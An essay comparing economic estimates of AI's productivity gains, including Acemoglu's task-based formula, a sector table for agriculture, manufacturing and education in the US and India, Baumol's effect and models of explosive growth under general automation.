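Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than three times his. Both estimates come from multiplying four uncertain numbers, so moderate differences in each number produce a large difference in the result.

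*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar formula but reaches a larger estimate. It multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a productivity boost of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%, for a gain of about 20%. But no task can save more than 100% of its cost, and a worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for each task. With a 64% saving, the total falls to about 7%. The calculation also leaves out whether automating each task would be profitable. If only 23% of the tasks were profitable to automate, as Acemoglu assumes, the gain would be less than 2%.

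Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast. In June 2026 he expected AI to raise total factor productivity by roughly 0.55% and GDP by 1% to 1.5% over the next decade, as Lichtenberg reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026). GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in new equipment. Infobae's *Daron Acemoglu, economista turco y premio nobel, sobre la productividad* (2026) gives 1.1% to 1.6% for GDP and reports his warning that even this may be too optimistic, because AI does best at tasks whose results are easy to check.

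He explained his reasoning in an essay for the first issue of a Microsoft AI magazine, The Humanist Review's *People & Technology* (2026). According to Inc. Russia, he thinks AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks by the end of the 2020s. These make up about 20% of work in the American economy. He expects firms to automate about a quarter of that work within ten years, or 5% of all work, based on how slowly electricity and computers spread. He admits that models have improved faster than he expected, but says there are still few applications that firms can easily introduce. Business Today quotes him as calling the figure "no more than a guesstimate".

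The 0.66% figure is a poor guide to gains on farms and in factories, because Acemoglu expects manufacturing jobs to take longer to automate and his formula includes only savings on labour. But the weed sprayer mostly saves herbicide, the chip factory's model saved silicon, and a monsoon forecast helps farmers choose what to plant.

### The sum for the United States and India

The table below estimates what tools for the three sectors might add to each economy. It assumes the same gains in both countries, so only the size of the sectors differs. The shares for agriculture and manufacturing are approximate, rounded figures for value added, taken from national accounts from around 2024. For education, the table uses spending because most schools have no sales. The American figure is the 6% of national income that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report. India's 4% is approximate and covers only public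 spending, so it leaves out the large sums that parents pay for private schools and tutoring.

| Sector | Assumed gain over ten years | US share of GDP | Added to US productivity | India's share of GDP | Added to India's productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 1% to 5% | 1% | 0.01% to 0.05% | 16% | 0.16% to 0.80% |
| Manufacturing | 1% to 5% | 10% | 0.10% to 0.50% | 13% | 0.13% to 0.65% |
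| Education | 1% to 10% | 6% | 0.06% to 0.60% | 4% | 0.04% to 0.40% |
| All three | | 17% | 0.17% to 1.15% | 33% | 0.33% to 1.85% |

Each gain is an average for a whole sector, including those who never use the tools, so the high figures are generous. If phone advice raised value added by 5.3% on half of India's farms, the sector would gain 2.7%. The high figure for factories, 5%, is more than the 4% gain in labour productivity that Aldasoro and colleagues found among European firms using AI. A 10% gain in education would require about a 30% improvement in a third of all teaching, from primary schools to universities.

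In the United States, agriculture would add far less to the economy than the other two sectors. Farms would have to gain ten times as much as factories to add the same amount. Manufacturing would add the most in the low case and education in the high case. In India, agriculture would add the most and education the least in both cases. But India's farms and factories are close enough in size that manufacturing would add more than agriculture if its gain were about a quarter larger.

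These amounts are small compared with ordinary growth. If the American economy grows by 2% a year, the high total equals about seven months of growth, spread over ten years. If India's economy grows by 6% a year, its high total equals less than four months of growth. The low totals equal about a month of growth in the United States and three weeks in India.

GDP also weights people by how much they earn. More than two fifths of India's workers are in agriculture, which produces only about 16% of GDP, so a gain there reaches many more poor households than an equal gain in manufacturing. A government might reasonably put farming first even if factories would add slightly more to GDP.

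### Education and the cost of adoption

This calculation works poorly for schools. Public schools do not charge pupils for each lesson, so statistical offices often value the schools' output by what it costs to run them. As a result, measured output may not change when software helps pupils learn 10% more for the same money, but it may rise when a school district buys expensive software that nobody uses.

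The real economic gain comes years later, when the pupils start work. Suppose a programme eventually raises each pupil's earnings by 2%. The first of them start work five years after it begins, and a career lasts 40 years. After ten years, five of the 40 age groups in the workforce have benefited. If labour earns 60% of GDP, the gain is

5/40 × 2% × 60% = 0.15% of GDP

After 45 years, when every worker has been through the programme, the gain is 1.2%. The table's high figure of 0.60% for American education would then be four times the gain in the first decade and half the eventual gain. The 2% is an assumption, and none of the software trials followed pupils into work.

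The sum also leaves out losses from adoption, such as the initial 1% to 2% fall in productivity at American manufacturers that took up AI. Technologies can take decades to spread. The Tribune's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* gives Acemoglu's comparison with electricity. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. If AI tools took as long, most of the high gains in the table would come after the ten years it covers.

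### Baumol's effect

When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, people may spend the savings on things that have not become cheaper to produce, such as haircuts or nursing care, rather than buy much more of what that sector makes. The improved sector's share of spending then shrinks, and so does the benefit from improving it further. Economists call this Baumol's effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

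Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Half make food, half care for people, and each produces one unit a year. People always want equal amounts of food and care.

| Food per food worker | Workers in food | Workers in care | Amount of each | Rise in living standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 82% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

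In an economy split evenly between food and care, doubling productivity in food gives a 33% gain, not 50%. Even unlimited food would only double living standards, because people would still have to provide the care. Hulten's theorem still holds, but it uses the sectors' starting shares, which change as the gain grows. For gains of 5% the change hardly matters, so Baumol's effect is a much bigger objection to predictions of explosive growth than to the table for India and the United States.

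If every farm in India harvests more grain, prices may fall enough to leave farmers with less income, because people buy only a little more grain when it gets cheaper. The country still gains from cheaper food, but it gets the full benefit only if people who are no longer needed on farms can find other work.

### Automation across the whole economy

Supporters of general AI want to avoid this limit by automating nearly everything, including the care. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a simple model to show why that could be so valuable. Production requires a great many different tasks. AI does some of them in unlimited amounts, and all the people and equipment move to the others. Output is then higher by a factor of

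f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

where f is the share of tasks AI cannot do, and ρ describes how easily some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is. If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, as in the example with food and care, the formula becomes 1 ÷ f. If ρ is −1, a little substitution is possible and the formula becomes 1 ÷ f².

| Tasks AI does | Output, fixed proportions | Output, ρ = −1 |
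|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as high | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |

Automation adds more to output as fewer tasks remain. With fixed proportions, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by only about 5%, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it. Even a 5% gain is far more than Acemoglu's 0.66%, although he also expects AI to take over about 5% of work. His figure is lower because he assumes that automating a task saves about a quarter of its labour cost, while in this model AI does the task at no cost.

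The paper distinguishes a one-time rise in output from permanently faster growth. A tenfold rise is a one-time change, but if it took 20 years, the economy would grow by about 12% a year over that period. The calculation leaves out the cost of chips and electricity, and it assumes that people who lose their jobs can immediately do different work, such as a driver becoming a nurse. The figures in the right-hand column are much too large to be forecasts.

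Under the formula, thousands of narrow tools could in principle reduce f as much as a single general system, much as Drexler imagined with his AI services. But each tool would need its own data, tests and customers. The last tasks left to automate are likely to be rare or unpredictable ones for which nobody has collected examples, and general AI has its biggest economic advantage there.

Acemoglu concedes much of this. He told Fortune that for really large productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". He doubts that such a system is near, because current models still perform badly at many aspects of real work. But his concession means that people who give up AGI for safety cannot also promise the growth its supporters predict.

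How much growth a country would give up by choosing narrow AI over general systems is disputed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that rates above 10% are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Jones, who thinks that "weak links", the tasks that AI cannot speed up, will hold growth back. It also cites a model in which growth can become explosive despite weak links if automation advances fast enough. That model includes the benefit of AI speeding up research, which the sum for the three sectors leaves out.

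Under Moll and Imas's cautious baseline of 4.5% annual growth, the American economy would be 27% larger after ten years than if it grew by 2% a year. Gains in the three sectors would add at most 1.15%. That comparison is unfair to narrow tools, since the three sectors make up only about 17% of the economy. If narrow tools brought the same average gain to the rest of the economy, the total would be between 1% and 6.8% (1.15 ÷ 0.17). This would be a substantial gain, though still much less than 27%, and the high end happens to match Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

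### Using the AI that already exists

One reply to the case for general automation is that firms have barely begun to use the AI they can already buy. In a 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, but only after a lot of adaptation. He makes an exception for some future break in the trend, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves.

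Speech recognition is an example of a capability that people were slow to use. Acemoglu has dictated with the Dragon program since 1997, when he developed hand problems. The program was already 95% accurate then, but company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems meant that consumers hardly benefited for the next two decades, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of his essay, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026). A later version had a claimed accuracy of 99%. Inc. Russia reports that he still has to reread every letter because the remaining errors can change what a sentence means.

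Acemoglu's formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from wider use of AI. If firms automated half of the tasks AI could do, instead of 23%, with no improvement in the technology, the gain would rise by about 0.8 percentage points, from 0.66% to 1.4%. That increase is smaller than the high estimate of 1.15% for American farms, factories and schools combined. If firms automated all of those tasks, the gain would rise by about 2.2 points, to 2.9%. That increase is nearly twice the estimate for the three sectors, but still far below the growth that supporters of AGI expect.

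Owners have good reasons to leave some of this potential unused. Acemoglu chose 23% because he thinks automating the other tasks would not be profitable. Better applications and cheaper installation could make more of them profitable to automate. More accurate models would help too, since rereading every letter uses up much of the time that dictation saves. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that AI already does reliably, where the main obstacle is that nobody has built a good product or trained people to use it.

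Most of the unused capability is in general models. Even the teacher's aid that Acemoglu's research group is developing needs a language model, though he says a medium-sized one is enough. That project could continue under a limit on more powerful models, but not under a rule against all general models.
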